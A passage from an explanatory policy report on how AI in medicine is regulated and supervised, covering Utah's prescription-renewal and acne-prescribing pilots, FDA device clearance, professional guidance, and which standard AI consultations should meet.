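
Utah has gone the other way by waiving some of its rules for supervised pilots. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for certain drugs, but can't start new ones or handle controlled substances. Physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. They then review a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state refused the medical board's request to suspend the pilot because physicians were still checking every renewal in advance. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence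 Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

Nolla's pilot, which began in September 2026, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

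The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own laws, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Bressman and colleagues say that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Penn LDI argues that this approach works better for a program that reads scans, which the FDA can test on a finite set of tasks, than for an LLM that also counsels patients.

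Professional guidance mostly concerns the physician who uses AI. The American College of Physicians wants physicians to keep making the decisions, and the American Medical Association calls the technology "augmented intelligence" to stress that its role is to assist. In the UK, the GMC's *Good medical practice* applies to registered doctors. A doctor who lets a chatbot explain a diagnosis presumably still has to check that the patient has understood it, but the chatbot's maker has no such duty under this guidance.

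None of these laws, pilots or professional positions requires evidence that an AI communicates as well as a physician. The Doctronic agreement comes closest, because its physician reviewers assess whether the AI took an accurate medication history and asked about symptoms properly, and its third phase adds a customer satisfaction score. But it has no benchmark for empathy or for whether patients understood the AI. The FDA can ask makers of home-use devices to show that ordinary people can operate them safely, but this tests whether people understand the product rather than their illness.

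### How the standard varies with the use

The four positions have different consequences for an AI that takes a history before a visit and for one that advises patients with no physician involved.

| Position | History before a visit | Advice with no physician |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Ask what a competent physician would ask, with equal courtesy | Also explain the problem, settle on a plan and follow it up |
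| Higher | Have a physician check every history | Monitor very large numbers of consultations, or prohibit the service |
| Relative | Do better than a form or a hurried start to the visit | Do better than whatever the patient would otherwise have used |
| Different | Check the record for invented or distorted answers | Also check what patients do after reading the advice |

Before a visit, the relative standard is reasonable for much of the history, because the physician can fill the gaps. If the AI doesn't ask about a patient's relatives, the doctor is little worse off than with no history at all. An invented answer is more dangerous than a missing one, since a doctor has no reason to repeat a question that the summary appears to answer. In the Boston study, AMIE summarised its understanding for the patient and invited corrections before giving an assessment, and the doctor received the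 full transcript as well as a summary. Both are sensible safeguards, though a busy doctor may read only the summary.

Even here, the AI's questions about emergencies should meet the physicians' standard, because patients may chat with it days before their appointment. If the woman with the headache had told AMIE that her sight had dimmed, her doctor might not have read even a perfect summary until Friday, which could have been too late. A clinic that dropped the Boston study's emergency screening and live supervision to save money would need much stronger evidence about the AI than that study provides.

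When no physician is involved, the AI has to do everything the patient needs from the consultation, including telling them clearly when to go to hospital, so the case for holding it to physicians' standards of conduct is strongest. The relative standard still matters as a minimum, because a service that leaves people worse off than their usual methods can't be justified. But meeting that minimum isn't enough if the service also discourages people from seeing a doctor they could have reached.

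The evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among the first 600 patients in Nolla's pilot, the true rate could still be about 0.5%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes would cause irritation or delay, but it would be far too high for an AI deciding which people with chest pain can stay at home.

A general chatbot is harder to judge because its users decide what to ask about. Utah's agreement covers only prescription renewals and excludes everything else on Doctronic's website. The company also offers a free, anonymous chat about any health problem, and it reported in its proposal that its system had already handled more than 14 million chats. If a woman described her headache in the free chat, none of the pilot's physicians would check the reply.
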